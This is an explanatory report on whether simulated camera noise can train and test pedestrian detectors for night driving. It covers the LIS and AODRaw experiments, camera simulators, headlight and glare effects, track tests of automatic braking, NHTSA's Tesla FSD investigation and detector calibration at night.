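The LIS experiment switched all the noise components on or off together, so it can't show which one matters most for training a detector. Researchers could find out by repeating the experiment with stripes, offsets and heavy tails removed one at a time, as Wei and colleagues did for denoisers.

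### What the average scores can hide

The LIS classes are bicycles, cars, motorcycles, buses, bottles, chairs, dining tables and televisions. The closest match between simulated and real training therefore provides no evidence about people, who are often smaller in the image than cars and have no reflectors or bright paint. Pais and colleagues studied people in AODRaw, but used simulated noise to test a detector, not to train one.

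Like the paired images used to test denoisers, these tests exclude most movement, because researchers transfer the labels from a clean image to a dark one. A pedestrian crossing in front of a moving car appears blurred as well as dark, and these tests don't show whether a detector trained on sharp simulated images would find the pedestrian.

The LIS result might have been worse with another camera. In Wei and colleagues' denoising tests, a simple noise model was nearly enough for two other Canon models, while simulating heavy-tailed noise greatly improved results for a Sony. If the Canon 5D Mark IV used for LIS is like those two Canons, its noise is easy to simulate. None of the tests used a car camera or a hot sensor.

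Average precision can also hide a complete failure on a small group of objects. Suppose that 2% of the objects in a test are distant people in dark clothes. If all objects count towards one score, a detector that misses all of these people loses at most about 2 points. That is roughly the gap between simulated and real training in LIS. The published averages don't show whether a detector does slightly worse on all objects or misses nearly all the faintest ones.

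Real training data would not necessarily solve this problem. Morawski, Chen and colleagues (2021), who made the NOD collection, separated extreme darkness, where most edges of an object are invisible, from milder conditions. Detectors trained on real low-light images still performed worse in extreme darkness, so a detector's average score also depends on how many of the test images are extremely dark. LIS lists the ISO setting and exposure ratio of its images, but neither gives the number of electrons per pixel. A developer therefore can't tell from scores on LIS how dark a street can be before the detector starts to miss objects.

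## Can simulated dark images show where a detector will fail?

To find out how dark a street can be before a detector starts to miss people, a developer needs test images at many known light levels. Real datasets contain few very dark images, and these also differ in other ways, such as how large the people appear and how much of them is visible. A simulation can darken one labelled scene in steps, so only the light changes.

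Errors in simulated noise are more dangerous in testing than in training, because there may be no test on real images to reveal them. If a simulation shows a detector failing below 3 electrons per pixel when it actually fails below 20, the developer will approve the camera for streets that are too dark for it to detect people.

### Steady scores on real images

The AODRaw dataset by Li and colleagues contains 135,601 labelled objects of 62 kinds, including 16,864 people, in images taken in daylight and low light and in clear weather, rain and fog. Their best detector scored 37.7% in clear daylight and 32.1% in low light, averaged over all 62 kinds. But "low light" describes the scene rather than how much light the sensor collected, and a long exposure at night can collect as many electrons as a short one by day.

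Pais and colleagues instead sorted people by the average number of electrons per pixel inside the box. They used a version of the same detector that works on overlapping slices of each raw image. The test images contain 4,690 people, who appear 9,650 times in the slices. The researchers divided these appearances into ten groups, with about 500 correct detections in each. Average precision stayed between 28% and 35% across the groups. It was 32% in the darkest group (3 to 34 electrons) and 28% in the brightest (5,152 to 34,287 electrons).

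Pais and colleagues argue that the real images include too few people in the dark to support the conclusion that light hardly matters, writing that fewer than 100 people have under 100 electrons per pixel. But their results table lists three groups below 96 electrons with about 500 correct detections each. Some people appear twice because the slices overlap, but that can't explain a fifteenfold difference. Even with the larger count, the darkest group is too broad to show what happens at 5 electrons, because people at 30 electrons could make up most of it.

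Another problem is that the comparison of light levels averaged over people of all sizes. Detection scores were 11% for people whose boxes covered less than 14,490 pixels (about 120 × 120), 36% for the next size group and 57% for the largest. If the photographers stood closer to people at night, the people's larger size in the images could have hidden a loss caused by darkness.

### The same people, darkened in steps

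To hold size constant, the researchers took the 500 best-lit people and simulated their images at a series of lower light levels. Average precision fell from about 30% at 1,000 electrons to less than 10% at 10 electrons, and below 3.5 electrons the detector detected none of them.

This test kept the gain at its daylight setting. A camera on automatic settings would raise the gain in the dark, so the paper's appendix repeats the test with the gain increased in proportion to the loss of light. The table gives average precision in percent.

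| Average electrons per pixel | Gain unchanged | Gain raised |
|---|---|---|
| 965 | 29 | 29 |
| 101 | 23 | 28 |
| 33 | 18 | 27 |
| 14 | 10 | 26 |
| 8 | 3 | 24 |
| 5 | 0 | 22 |
| 3 | 0 | 20 |
| 2 | not tested | 19 |

(Three of the paper's tables seem to list their overlap thresholds in reverse order, but this doesn't affect the averaged scores used here.)

Raising the gain adds no electrons, so a shortage of light can't explain most of the collapse in the middle column. The detector apparently fails because the pixel values are closer to black than any it has learned to use. Rounding may also contribute. The best-lit person in the test images averages 34,287 electrons, but a 14-bit file can't store a number above 16,383, so that image's gain must be below 0.48. At that gain, 3.5 electrons raise the stored value by less than 2.

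With the gain raised, the simulated results are also easier to reconcile with the real ones. Both are nearly flat down to about 30 electrons. Below that, the simulation predicts a moderate decline, to 20% at 3 electrons, but the real images in that range are too few or too coarsely grouped to check this.

Unchanged gain is sometimes realistic. A camera usually applies one gain setting to the whole image, and on a street with headlights that setting may be low. The pixels showing a person in the shadows then collect few electrons and have values close to black, as in the middle column. But the rest of that image is bright, whereas the simulation darkened everything. Neither version of the test shows whether the detector would find this person.

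### Real and simulated darkness compared

Pais and colleagues also checked whether the detector scores the same on real and simulated dark images. In each of three runs, they chose 500 people from normally lit images and paired each with a person of similar size from a real low-light image. They thinned the well-lit image until the person in it had as many electrons per pixel as the person in the real dark image, and set the gain to match. For comparison, they made another version by scaling, which leaves too little noise.

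The table gives average precision in percent, with the standard deviation across the three runs.

| Required overlap | Real dark images | Thinned | Scaled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of ten thresholds | 30 ± 2 | 31 ± 1 | 33 ± 1 |
| 0.50 | 63 ± 3 | 62 ± 4 | 65 ± 3 |
| 0.60 | 51 ± 4 | 52 ± 2 | 55 ± 1 |
| 0.70 | 33 ± 3 | 38 ± 1 | 40 ± 1 |
| 0.75 | 24 ± 4 | 29 ± 2 | 31 ± 1 |
| 0.80 | 15 ± 2 | 18 ± 1 | 19 ± 1 |

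The detector's averaged score is close on thinned and real images, as are its scores at lenient thresholds. At stricter thresholds, it scores 3 to 5 points higher on the thinned images. The paper mentions a gap at a threshold of 0.80, and the error bars don't overlap at 0.70 either.

The researchers suggest that the gap may come from the labels. People who label real dark images can't see exactly where a body ends, while the thinned images keep their accurate daylight labels. This would explain why the gap appears only when the boxes have to match closely. But the same pattern would appear if simulated noise blurred outlines less than real darkness does, and the experiment can't show which explanation is correct.

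The gain affected the score more than the noise did. Scaled images with the gain left unchanged scored 26%. Setting the gain correctly added 7 points, while replacing scaling with thinning changed the score by 2. The steep decline to zero therefore comes from a procedure whose images did not resemble real ones in this comparison. Also matching the read noise and black level to the real image did not change the averaged score. The detector may tolerate such errors, or most of the selected people may have been too well lit for read noise to matter.

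Two other features of the experiment could make the agreement look better than it is. First, the simulated images are darkened daytime scenes without headlights, while most of the real ones were taken at night, so two errors may have cancelled out. For example, glare may make the real scenes harder, while people in the daytime scenes may have been partly hidden more often. Second, the detector trained on simulated noise before it saw any real raw images, so it may find simulated noise unusually easy.

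Four of the six authors list an affiliation with Dotphoton, a Swiss imaging company that also helped fund the lead author's doctorate. This is a reason to want the work repeated independently. To their credit, they published the gain results that weaken their main finding.

### What an equivalence test would need

Pais and colleagues call scores statistically indistinguishable when their error bars overlap. Small experiments have wide error bars, which often overlap even when the scores really differ. An equivalence test requires anyone who claims that two things are the same to provide evidence for it. The researcher states the largest acceptable difference in advance, then calculates a confidence interval, the range of true differences that fit the data reasonably well. The simulation passes only if the whole interval lies within the limit.

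If we treat the runs as independent, the published figures give a rough 90% interval of about −2 to +4 points for the difference in averaged score between thinned and real images. At an overlap of 0.75, where the error bars also overlap, the interval is about −1 to +11 points. With a 5-point limit on the difference, the averaged score would pass but the score at 0.75 would not.

A better experiment would compare the same people in real and simulated darkness. Researchers could put a camera on a tripod at night, take a long and a short exposure of people standing still, and simulate the short exposure from the long one. Both dark images would contain the same headlights and shadows, so the comparison would isolate the noise. The long exposure would also supply accurate labels for both. A separate test of whether a darkened noon scene can stand in for a night scene would need photographs of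 the same street at both times.

The test also needs enough people at each light level, since good agreement at 100 electrons is weak evidence of good agreement at 5 electrons. Suppose the limit is a difference of 5 percentage points in the share of people missed, and the detector finds one person in five in only the real image or only the simulated one. Even if the true miss rates are equal, the test needs about 690 people at each light level to have an 80% chance of passing. AODRaw's test images contain 4,690 people in total. The researcher should count misses at the confidence threshold the car will use, and compare false alarms too.

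A pass would apply only to the detector tested. Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, distinguish the reality gap, which is how far a simulation departs from the world, from the performance gap, which is how differently a particular system performs in the two. The performance gap depends on the system's robustness as well as the simulation's accuracy, so a fragile system can have a large gap even in a good simulation. A developer who retrains the detector would therefore have to repeat at least part of the test.

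### Do rankings on corrupted pictures carry over?

Most robustness tests use finished pictures. The standard corruption benchmarks, such as ImageNet-C for ImageNet pictures, degrade clean images in 15 ways, including Gaussian noise, shot noise, blur, fog and JPEG compression. Researchers use the scores mainly to rank networks. Ranking requires a less accurate simulation than finding the light level at which one network fails, because a ranking can be right when every score is wrong. If three networks score 60%, 50% and 40% on simulated images and 30%, 20% and 10% on real ones, the two sets of scores correlate perfectly, but the simulation overstates every score by 30 points.

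Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025), in *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, compared how networks that label every pixel of a street scene rank under simulated and real corruptions. They trained the networks on clear street pictures, then tested them on corrupted versions of such pictures and on ACDC, a collection of real photographs taken in fog, rain and snow and at night. The correlation between the networks' average scores on the two tests was 0.759, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship and 0 is none. They conclude that simulated corruptions are a reliable stand-in for real conditions when comparing networks.

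The correlation varied greatly between conditions, however. It was 0.867 for snow, 0.349 for fog and only 0.270 for night, so the simulated night scores accounted for about 7% of the variation in the real ones. The night comparison used the benchmark's standard brightness corruption, which makes pictures lighter, so the weak correlation isn't surprising. The result is a good reason not to use that corruption as a test for night driving, but it isn't evidence for or against simulated shot noise or thinning.

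Real photographs taken at different camera settings provide another check. To build ImageNet-ES, Baek, Park and colleagues (2024) displayed 2,000 pictures on a screen in a dark room and took about 202,000 photographs of them (*Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution*). The test set combines three settings each of ISO, shutter speed and aperture, with the room lights on or off. The light reaching the sensor varied about 2,600-fold, so the set includes severely overexposed images as well as dark ones.

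They also retrained one classifier, ResNet-50, with several methods and tested each version on both ImageNet-C and ImageNet-ES. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Additional training images | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-ES |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51.0 | 49.6 |
| Mild digital changes | 51.7 | 50.4 |
| Mild and strong digital changes | 57.4 | 49.1 |
| Real captures at varied settings | 51.8 | 55.8 |
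| Real captures and mild digital changes | 51.4 | 54.5 |
| Real captures and all digital changes | 57.9 | 53.7 |

Strong digital changes raised the ImageNet-C score by 5.7 points but slightly lowered the score on the real captures in ImageNet-ES. Across the six versions of the network, the correlation between the two scores was −0.15, so a developer could have predicted almost nothing about a version's ImageNet-ES score from its ImageNet-C score. Six versions of one network are a small sample, and the captures used for training came from the same camera and room as the test.

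The results look more favourable when the comparison is between different networks. Baek and colleagues tested 11 ready-made classifiers and found that accuracy on the original pictures correlated at 0.91 with accuracy over all the manual settings. Networks that do better on one set of images tend to do better on others too. The figure of 0.759 for corrupted street scenes is therefore hard to interpret without the same figure for clean ones, since the corruptions may add little to what an ordinary test already predicts.

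Camera settings had a large effect here too. ResNet-50 correctly classified 32.2% of the pictures taken with automatic exposure and 80.1% of those taken at the best manual setting, which the researchers chose after seeing the test results. Like the effect of gain on AODRaw, this suggests that a simulated test has to reproduce both the camera's noise and the way it sets exposure.

ImageNet-ES is a poor test of perception on dark streets because it photographs pictures on a screen, which stay bright when the lamps are off. *Adaptive Camera Sensor for Vision Models* (2025) uses a successor, ImageNet-ES-Diverse. *Measurement Plasticity* (2025) describes this dataset as 192,000 photographs of printed pictures under six kinds of lighting. Prints darken with the room, but unlike street scenes, they are flat and motionless.

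The experiments on AODRaw show that a simulated low-light test can mislead about the size of an improvement. Li and colleagues darkened simulated raw images to a tenth of their brightness. A classifier trained on ordinary pictures lost 14.0 points of accuracy, but one trained on simulated raw images lost only 4.6, which suggests a large advantage in the dark. They then built a detector on each classifier and trained both detectors on real raw images. The detector built on the second classifier had an advantage of 0.8 points on real low-light images, no more than its 0.9 points in clear daylight. Training on real images may have taught both detectors to handle darkness, so the simulated test may have been right about the classifiers even though it didn't predict how the finished detectors would compare.

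### Checks of camera simulators

Some simulators start from a three-dimensional model of the scene and calculate how light passes through the lens to the sensor. They can add headlights to a night street, which thinning a daytime image can't do, but they also have more parts that can be wrong.

For *Accurate smartphone camera simulation using 3D scenes*, Lyu, Goossens and colleagues (2022) built a real box with coloured walls and a lamp, modelled it on a computer and compared raw images from a Google Pixel 4a with simulated ones. They report that the simulation accurately matched the blur, depth of field, colour response, reflections between surfaces and sensor noise. Some of this agreement came from fitting the simulation to the phone. The colour readings matched to within 8.9% after the researchers estimated a correction from the phone's own images. The lens model predicted that brightness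 would fall by 60% towards the edge of the image, but it actually fell by 70%, so they switched to the measured value. Without that change, the simulated sensor would collect a third more electrons from a person near the edge than the real sensor would.

Lyu and colleagues tested noise by comparing standard deviations in regions of different brightness. This is a sound test of noise strength, but it is insensitive to errors that pixels share, such as faint stripes or a wrong black level. These errors matter most for large, dim objects.

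*ISETHDR* extends the comparison to traffic at night. The flare around the headlights is very similar in size in its real and simulated Pixel 4a images, which have exposures from 5 to 40 milliseconds. The cyclist in the real images and the motorcyclist in the simulated ones both become easier to see as the exposure lengthens, until flare covers much of them at 40 milliseconds. The comparison is visual and includes no detection scores. *TaCOS* (2024) describes another simulator, whose developers calibrated its noise model on a physical camera and extended it to other exposure times and gains. Calibration sets a model's parameters, but checking the model takes separate photographs, preferably at settings the developers didn't use for calibration.

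Jungerman, Sadekar and colleagues (2026), in *VisionSIM*, simulate ordinary cameras and several less common sensors. They compared five of the latter with real devices:

| Sensor | Scene | Difference between simulated and real |
|---|---|---|
| Thermal camera | Mug filling with hot tea | 7.6% of the mug's temperature rise |
| Depth camera using modulated light | Stop sign | 0.13 radians of phase, or 2% of a full cycle |
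| Event camera, which reports changes in brightness | Auditorium | 1.5% for increases, 5.8% for decreases |
| SPAD camera | Ordinary video as input | 0.221 simulated and 0.229 measured for photon detections |
| SPAD lidar | Reflective sign in a laboratory | Depth error 1.53 metres smaller after modelling the sensor's faults |

These results are encouraging for sensors that simulators often treat as perfect, but none of the five comparisons covers ordinary camera noise. Most also compare totals or averages, and a simulated SPAD camera could produce the right number of detections in the wrong places, for example if it leaves out crosstalk between neighbouring pixels. Jungerman and colleagues acknowledge that they tested the lidar model on one device and few scenes.

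They also used the simulator to choose between two sets of sensors for a robot in dim light. A ready-made detector failed on images reconstructed from an ordinary camera and an event camera, but it found the object with 90% confidence when the images came from a single-photon camera and a motion sensor. The researchers caution that the result also depends on the software that reconstructs the images. They didn't repeat the comparison with real hardware, so the result is a prediction, and a buyer would still need to test both sets in a dark room.

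## How much of the failure of camera perception at night is due to sensor noise?

Sensor noise causes some of the failures of camera perception at night, but its share is hard to measure because many other conditions also change after dark. Exposures get longer, so moving objects blur. Headlights light the road unevenly and shine into oncoming cameras. Dark clothes blend into the background, lamps shift colours, and people may cross the road in different places. In a German test reported in 2026, cars that stopped for a dummy in plain clothes failed to stop for one in reflective clothes. Reflective clothes send far more light back to the camera, so a shortage of light can hardly explain those failures.

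### Exposure, blur and gain

A camera collects more light if it exposes for longer, but anything that moves across the image during the exposure blurs. Suppose a car camera has a focal length of 2,000 pixels, so that an object 1 metre wide covers 67 pixels at a distance of 30 metres. The car drives at 50 km/h, and a person stands 30 metres ahead and 3 metres to the side of its path. The blur in pixels is

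blur = f · X · v · t / Z²

where f is the focal length in pixels, X the person's distance to the side, v the car's speed, t the exposure time and Z the distance ahead. If the car is turning, the whole image also sweeps sideways. The last column of the table gives this blur for a turn of 20 degrees per second, as at a street corner. The pixel collects 4 electrons in 5 milliseconds.

| Exposure in milliseconds | Electrons per pixel | Signal-to-noise ratio, shot noise alone | Ratio with read noise of 2 electrons | Blur of the person, driving straight | Blur from turning |
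|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 | 2.0 | 1.4 | 0.5 | 3.5 |
| 10 | 8 | 2.8 | 2.3 | 0.9 | 7 |
| 20 | 16 | 4.0 | 3.6 | 1.9 | 14 |

Under shot noise alone, quadrupling the exposure doubles the signal-to-noise ratio and quadruples the motion blur. With 2 electrons of read noise, the ratio increases by a factor of 2.5. Long exposures are therefore most justified in the darkest scenes, where read noise matters most.

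A pedestrian on a collision course blurs less than one standing at the roadside. Someone walking towards the car's path at 5 km/h covers the 3 metres in the time the car takes to travel its 30 metres. They stay in the same direction as seen from the car, so their own movement cancels the sideways blur. Only their swinging limbs and slowly growing outline still blur.

Turning is a bigger problem. A leg 12 centimetres wide covers 8 pixels at 30 metres, and 14 pixels of blur turn it into a streak 22 pixels wide with 57% of its original contrast. The light from the leg is still in the image, and a detector given the exact blur could add it up. If the target were faint and shot noise were the only noise, quadrupling the exposure during the turn would raise such a detector's signal-to-noise ratio by a factor of 1.5 for the leg and 1.9 for a torso half a metre wide, compared with 2 if nothing moved.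 A real network isn't given the blur, and if it was trained only on sharp images, the longer exposure may make it worse.

Raising the gain lets the camera keep the exposure short without storing very low numbers, but it adds no electrons and makes bright areas overflow sooner. The camera can also take four exposures of 5 milliseconds and add them after aligning them. The sum has the same 16 electrons as one long exposure, but it includes read noise from four readouts instead of one. With a read noise of 2 electrons, its signal-to-noise ratio is 2.8 instead of 3.6. With 0.25 electrons, as in a photon-counting sensor, it is 3.97 instead of 3.99, so the sensor avoids most of the blur with almost no loss in signal-to-noise ratio. However, software has to align the frames correctly, which is difficult when each one is very noisy.

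### Headlights, clothing and glare

On an unlit road, a person's image gets noisier with distance. Headlight illumination falls roughly with the square of the distance, so a person twice as far away receives about a quarter of the light. They also cover a quarter as many pixels, so the camera collects about a sixteenth as many electrons from them in total. From shot noise alone, the signal-to-noise ratio for the whole person falls to about a quarter.

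The distance that matters depends on the brakes and the road. Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception*, calculate the stopping distance in metres as

s · r / 3.6 + s² / (250 · f)

where s is the speed in km/h, r the reaction time in seconds and f here the friction between tyre and road. At 48 km/h with a reaction time of 1 second, the car needs 26 metres on dry asphalt and 51 on wet. On the wet road it has to detect the person at nearly twice the distance, with about a quarter of the headlight illumination. If it detects them too late, an investigator might blame the rain, although the same camera with less noise could have seen the person in time.

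Dark clothing reduces the contrast between person and background, and noise limits how small a contrast the detector can find. But if a coat reflects the same amount of light as the road behind it, even a noiseless camera would record no difference between them.

Much of the harm from glare comes from the noise it adds. Suppose a person produces 6 electrons per pixel and the road behind them 4, with 2 electrons of read noise. The difference is 2 electrons, and the noise at a road pixel is 2.8. If light from an oncoming headlight scatters inside the lens and adds 100 electrons to every pixel, the difference is still 2 electrons, but the noise rises to 10.4. Software can subtract the average brightness of the flare but not its shot noise. A longer exposure helps until the flare saturates the pixels. To simulate this, a developer must add the flare before drawing the Poisson noise, because adding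 a smooth haze to a finished noisy image would leave out the extra noise.

Coloured lamps also make the noise uneven across colour channels. If blue pixels collect a quarter as many electrons as green ones under a yellowish street lamp, white balance multiplies the blue values by four. With shot noise alone, the blue noise is then twice as strong as the green, and grey areas become speckled with colour.

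Low-light scenes also differ in how they are lit. Loh and Chan sorted their 7,363 low-light images into ten types of lighting, including a single visible lamp, several strong lamps, a bright object in dark surroundings, and objects in deep shadow during daylight. A camera could collect the same number of electrons per pixel from a person in all of these scenes, and the person could still be much harder to find in some than in others.

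### Dividing the loss between causes

Because the causes interact, their shares of the loss need not add up in any simple way. Suppose a detector finds these percentages of the people in four versions of the same scenes:

| | Sharp images | Blurred images |
|---|---|---|
| Little noise | 90 | 80 |
| Strong noise | 80 | 50 |

Noise and blur together lower performance by 40 points. Adding noise lowers it by 10 points on the sharp images and by 30 on the blurred ones, so noise explains a quarter or three quarters of the loss, depending on whether it is added before or after the blur. Researchers can't divide the loss between the two causes if they report only the results for clean, sharp images and for noisy, blurred ones.

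The paired exposures in the LIS collection come closest to isolating noise in real images, because only the exposure differed within each pair. Scores were 6.7 points lower in the dark, and most of that drop is probably due to noise. However, the experiment left out people and was not designed to measure blur or glare.

In simulated tests by Pais and colleagues at 14 electrons per pixel, raising the gain recovered 16 of the 19 points their detector had lost, so noise can explain only a small part of that decline. Noise might account for a quite different share in a detector that had learned to handle very low pixel values.

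Vassilev and colleagues at NIST, the US standards institute, compared a wider range of driving conditions. They tested five ready-made detectors on stop signs, mostly in a driving simulator, and used recordings from a test vehicle as a qualitative check. They report that reduced light, for example from fog or a low sun, harmed detection most. But fog also washes out contrast, and a low sun can shine into the lens, so their results don't show how much of the harm came from sensor noise.

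None of these three experiments separates noise from blur, glare and clothing on real driving data. To do so, a researcher would have to vary each factor while keeping the others fixed, with enough people in every combination.

### Track tests of automatic braking

Cars have become much better at braking for pedestrians at night. AAA, the federation of American motor clubs, tested cars from the 2024 and 2025 model years on a closed course. According to AAA's *Full Report* (2025), each car drove at 25 mph (40 km/h) towards an adult dummy crossing its path at a right angle. AAA's *Performance of Pedestrian Automatic Emergency Braking Systems* (2025) reports that the cars avoided a collision in 60% of night tests, up from 0% in similar tests in 2019, with large differences between models.

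The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) introduced its own night test in August 2022. Carrier Management (2022) reports that only four of the first 23 vehicles earned the top rating and more than half earned a basic rating or no credit. IIHS's *Few vehicles excel in new nighttime test of pedestrian autobrake* reports that 19 of the same 23 earned one of the two highest ratings in daylight. IIHS's *Front crash prevention* describes the current test, which runs both adult scenarios in the dark. In one, the dummy crosses the road while the car approaches at 12 or 25 mph (19 or 40 km/h). In the other, it walks along the edge of the lane, facing away from the car, which approaches at 25 or 37 mph (40 or 60 km/h). For 2026, IIHS made a good rating in its pedestrian test a condition of its highest safety award, which gives carmakers a strong incentive to do well in these particular scenarios.

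The best clue to the cause of the night-time losses comes from an earlier set of IIHS tests. In IIHS's *Pedestrian crash avoidance systems cut crashes — but not in the dark*, the cars' scores generally dropped from superior in daylight to advanced in the dark with high beams and basic with low beams. The exception was a Volkswagen Taos that relied on radar alone, which had the worst daylight score of the group but did about as well in the dark. Since radar doesn't need light, this suggests that the other cars did worse because their cameras did. But a stronger beam also improves contrast and reaches farther, besides increasing the number of electrons per pixel, so comparing high and low beams doesn't isolate the effect of noise.

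Headlights also matter on real roads. IIHS reports that vehicles with good headlight ratings have 23% fewer pedestrian crashes at night than those with poor ratings. Good headlights also help human drivers see, so better camera perception can't explain the whole difference. Of the headlight systems tested on 2026 models, 46% earned a good rating, and about 17% were rated marginal or poor because they lit the road badly, dazzled oncoming drivers or both.

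### The reflective-clothing problem

Reflective clothing should make detection easier if noise is the main obstacle. It returns much of the headlight beam towards the car, so the pixels collect more electrons and the signal-to-noise ratio rises. Yet in AAA's night tests, the effect of high-visibility clothing ranged from better avoidance to a complete loss of detection, depending on the car. By day the clothing did no harm and sometimes helped. IIHS's *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* raises the same concern, based on tests of three 2023 car models.

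The German motoring club ADAC then tested six cars, including a Tesla Model Y, a BYD Seal and a Mercedes CLA, as the news site Fakti.bg reported in *ADAC*. ADAC first found the speed at which each car could still stop for a dummy without warning clothing. At that speed, every car also stopped for an adult in a simple warning vest, but almost all reacted too late to one in standard reflective workwear. All six recognised a child in dark clothing, but only the Mercedes recognised a child with reflective clothing and a school backpack.

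ADAC suspects that the fault lies more in the software that classifies road users than in the sensors. This seems plausible, because bright strips can break up the outline of a body into pieces that are rare in a network's training data. A very bright strip could also contribute by saturating its pixels or by making the camera reduce its exposure, which darkens the rest of the person. The cars' success with dark clothing doesn't show that noise is harmless, because ADAC had chosen speeds at which they could cope with ordinary clothes. At higher speeds, they would have needed to detect the dummy from farther away, and noise might well have contributed to failures.

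These results show a weakness in simulated training images that has little to do with the noise model. A daylight photograph darkened by thinning lacks the light from headlights, so the reflective strips on a worker's jacket don't light up as they would at night. A network could be trained on images with perfectly simulated noise, none of which contain a glowing strip. It is not publicly known whether the makers of these six cars trained their networks on such images.

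### The investigation of Tesla's software in reduced visibility

The US road-safety agency NHTSA is investigating whether Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD), a driver-assistance system that relies only on cameras, detects poor camera visibility and warns the driver in time. According to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), the agency upgraded the case on 18 March 2026 to an engineering analysis, a more detailed second stage covering an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles. The case includes nine crashes, one of them fatal, and NHTSA is examining six more incidents that may be related.

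NHTSA found that in the crashes it reviewed, the software missed common conditions that impaired the cameras, or gave a warning only immediately before the crash. Tesla concluded that an update to its system for detecting poor visibility might have affected three of the nine crashes. NHTSA also believes that limits in Tesla's data and labelling may have led to under-reporting.

NHTSA's investigation of Tesla is mainly about glare, fog and airborne dust. In its 2 July letter, *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), the agency defines reduced visibility as conditions that the vehicle cannot clear, and notes that headlights may clear darkness. It asks Tesla for detection distances in clear and well-lit conditions, fog, smoke and glare, but not in the dark.

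NHTSA also wants to know about "direct photon-counting", which Tesla said in April 2025 eliminates the harmful effects of glare on its cameras. The name suggests sensors that register single photons, but NHTSA's questions concern a software update for existing cars, and software can't give an ordinary sensor that ability. Tesla may mean that its network uses the sensor's readings before the usual image processing. NHTSA has asked for a technical description, test results, and Tesla's view of whether the update would have improved detection in each crash.

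On 6 August, NHTSA gave Tesla until 23 September to complete eight of its answers, including those on photon-counting tests and the individual crashes (*Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01*, 2026). The case was still open then, and these documents contain no recall order or final finding of a defect.

### Why tests and crash reports can't identify the cause

A track test shows whether a car braked, which depends on many components. If it didn't brake, the camera may have collected too little light, the detector may have given the person too low a confidence score, or the braking software may have waited for more frames. A car that did brake may have relied on radar after its camera detected nothing. Testers outside the company usually have neither the raw images nor the training data. AAA's improvement from 0% to 60% could therefore have come from better headlights,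 sensors or networks, or from a lower threshold for braking, without any improvement in simulated noise.

Crash reports are even less conclusive. On 13 October 2026, a Tesla drove into a closed section of a California freeway and hit a parked patrol car, seriously injuring two officers. Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* reports that the driver said he had been asleep with FSD engaged, but investigators had not confirmed that it was on. It was nearly midnight, but flares and emergency lights marked the scene. If FSD was driving, noise, glare, the unusual road layout or a fault unrelated to vision could each have contributed. Crash reports also omit people the camera missed but the car didn't hit, so we can't calculate a miss rate from them.

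If a car fails to detect a dummy on the test track, the carmaker could test whether noise contributed. Engineers would park the car where it should have detected the dummy, record a hundred raw frames, and run the detector on single frames and on their average. If the detector finds the dummy only in the average, random noise contributed to the miss. If it fails on both, the more likely causes are low contrast, an unfamiliar appearance or a sensor error that persists from frame to frame. Repeating the test with the car or the dummy moving would add motion blur. To attribute the miss to training on simulated noise, the engineers would also need to show that a second version of the detector, trained on real dark images of the same scenes, succeeds where the first one failed.

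## Can a system tell that it no longer sees reliably?

A moving car has to recognise within a few frames that its camera or detector has become unreliable, because it can't record a hundred exposures of the same scene to check whether noise is hiding someone. It can measure many conditions that make misses likely, such as too little light or an overheated sensor. But monitors designed to detect the misses themselves either overlook many of them or raise many false alarms.

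### Why a miss leaves no warning

If a detector misses a pedestrian, it may draw no box and therefore give no confidence score. Sometimes it draws a box with a confidence of, say, 8%, but the software discards it along with many false ones.

Riedlinger, Maag and Gottschalk (2025), in *Towards Reliable Detection of Empty Space*, trace the problem to training. The detector learns from labelled objects and treats everything else as background, so it never learns to estimate the probability that an area is empty. Their own detector predicts how densely object centres are distributed over the image. Adding up the density over a region gives the expected number of objects there, Λ. If the objects follow a Poisson distribution, the region is empty with probability exp(−Λ). For example, if Λ is 0.05 for the road ahead, there is a 95% chance that it is clear.

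They report that these probabilities are well calibrated for regions of street scenes. The model represents ambiguity within an image, but it would need another method to account for images unlike its training data. Real dark images may differ from the training data if the simulated noise was wrong.

### Confidence can stay accurate while recall falls

A detector's confidence is calibrated if it matches how often the detector is right. Of 100 boxes with a confidence of 80%, about 80 should contain a real object. Researchers usually measure miscalibration with the expected calibration error. They group boxes by confidence, take the difference between average confidence and the share of correct boxes in each group, and average the differences, weighted by the number of boxes in each group.

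In *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026) trained detectors on clear daytime street pictures and tested them on real night pictures from ACDC. The table gives, in percent, the share of people each detector found and its calibration error over people and three kinds of vehicle.

| Detector | People found by day | People found at night | Calibration error by day | Calibration error at night |
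|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO11m | 55.2 | 36.2 | 2.1 | 1.4 |
| Faster R-CNN | 59.2 | 39.0 | 20.2 | 25.6 |
| DETR | 55.0 | 31.0 | 43.8 | 57.9 |

YOLO11m missed nearly two thirds of the people at night, yet its calibration error was lower than by day. This is possible because calibration error is measured only on the boxes a detector draws. Suppose it draws ten boxes with 80% confidence by day and eight are correct. If it draws five such boxes at night and four are correct, its confidence is just as accurate, but it has found half as many people.

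YOLO11m's low error may also make it look better calibrated than it is. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) points out that many boxes have a confidence near zero. These boxes are easy to calibrate, since nearly all of them are wrong, and they can dominate the average. DETR was a weak detector even by day, so better-trained networks of the same type may not have such a large error.

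The night pictures came from a different collection than the daytime ones, so they differed in more than darkness. But YOLO11m's average precision for people fell only 10% on fog pictures from the night collection, compared with 35% on the night pictures, so the change of collection probably explains little of the loss at night.

Darkness alone does not necessarily lower confidence either. For *PaniCar* (2025), researchers filmed a car every 15 minutes as daylight faded and ran four ready-made detectors on the videos. The detectors' confidence stayed high even in darkness, unless the car's emergency lights were flashing. A system that used low confidence to detect darkness would have had no warning. However, the test used only one car, and a car is easier to detect than a distant person.

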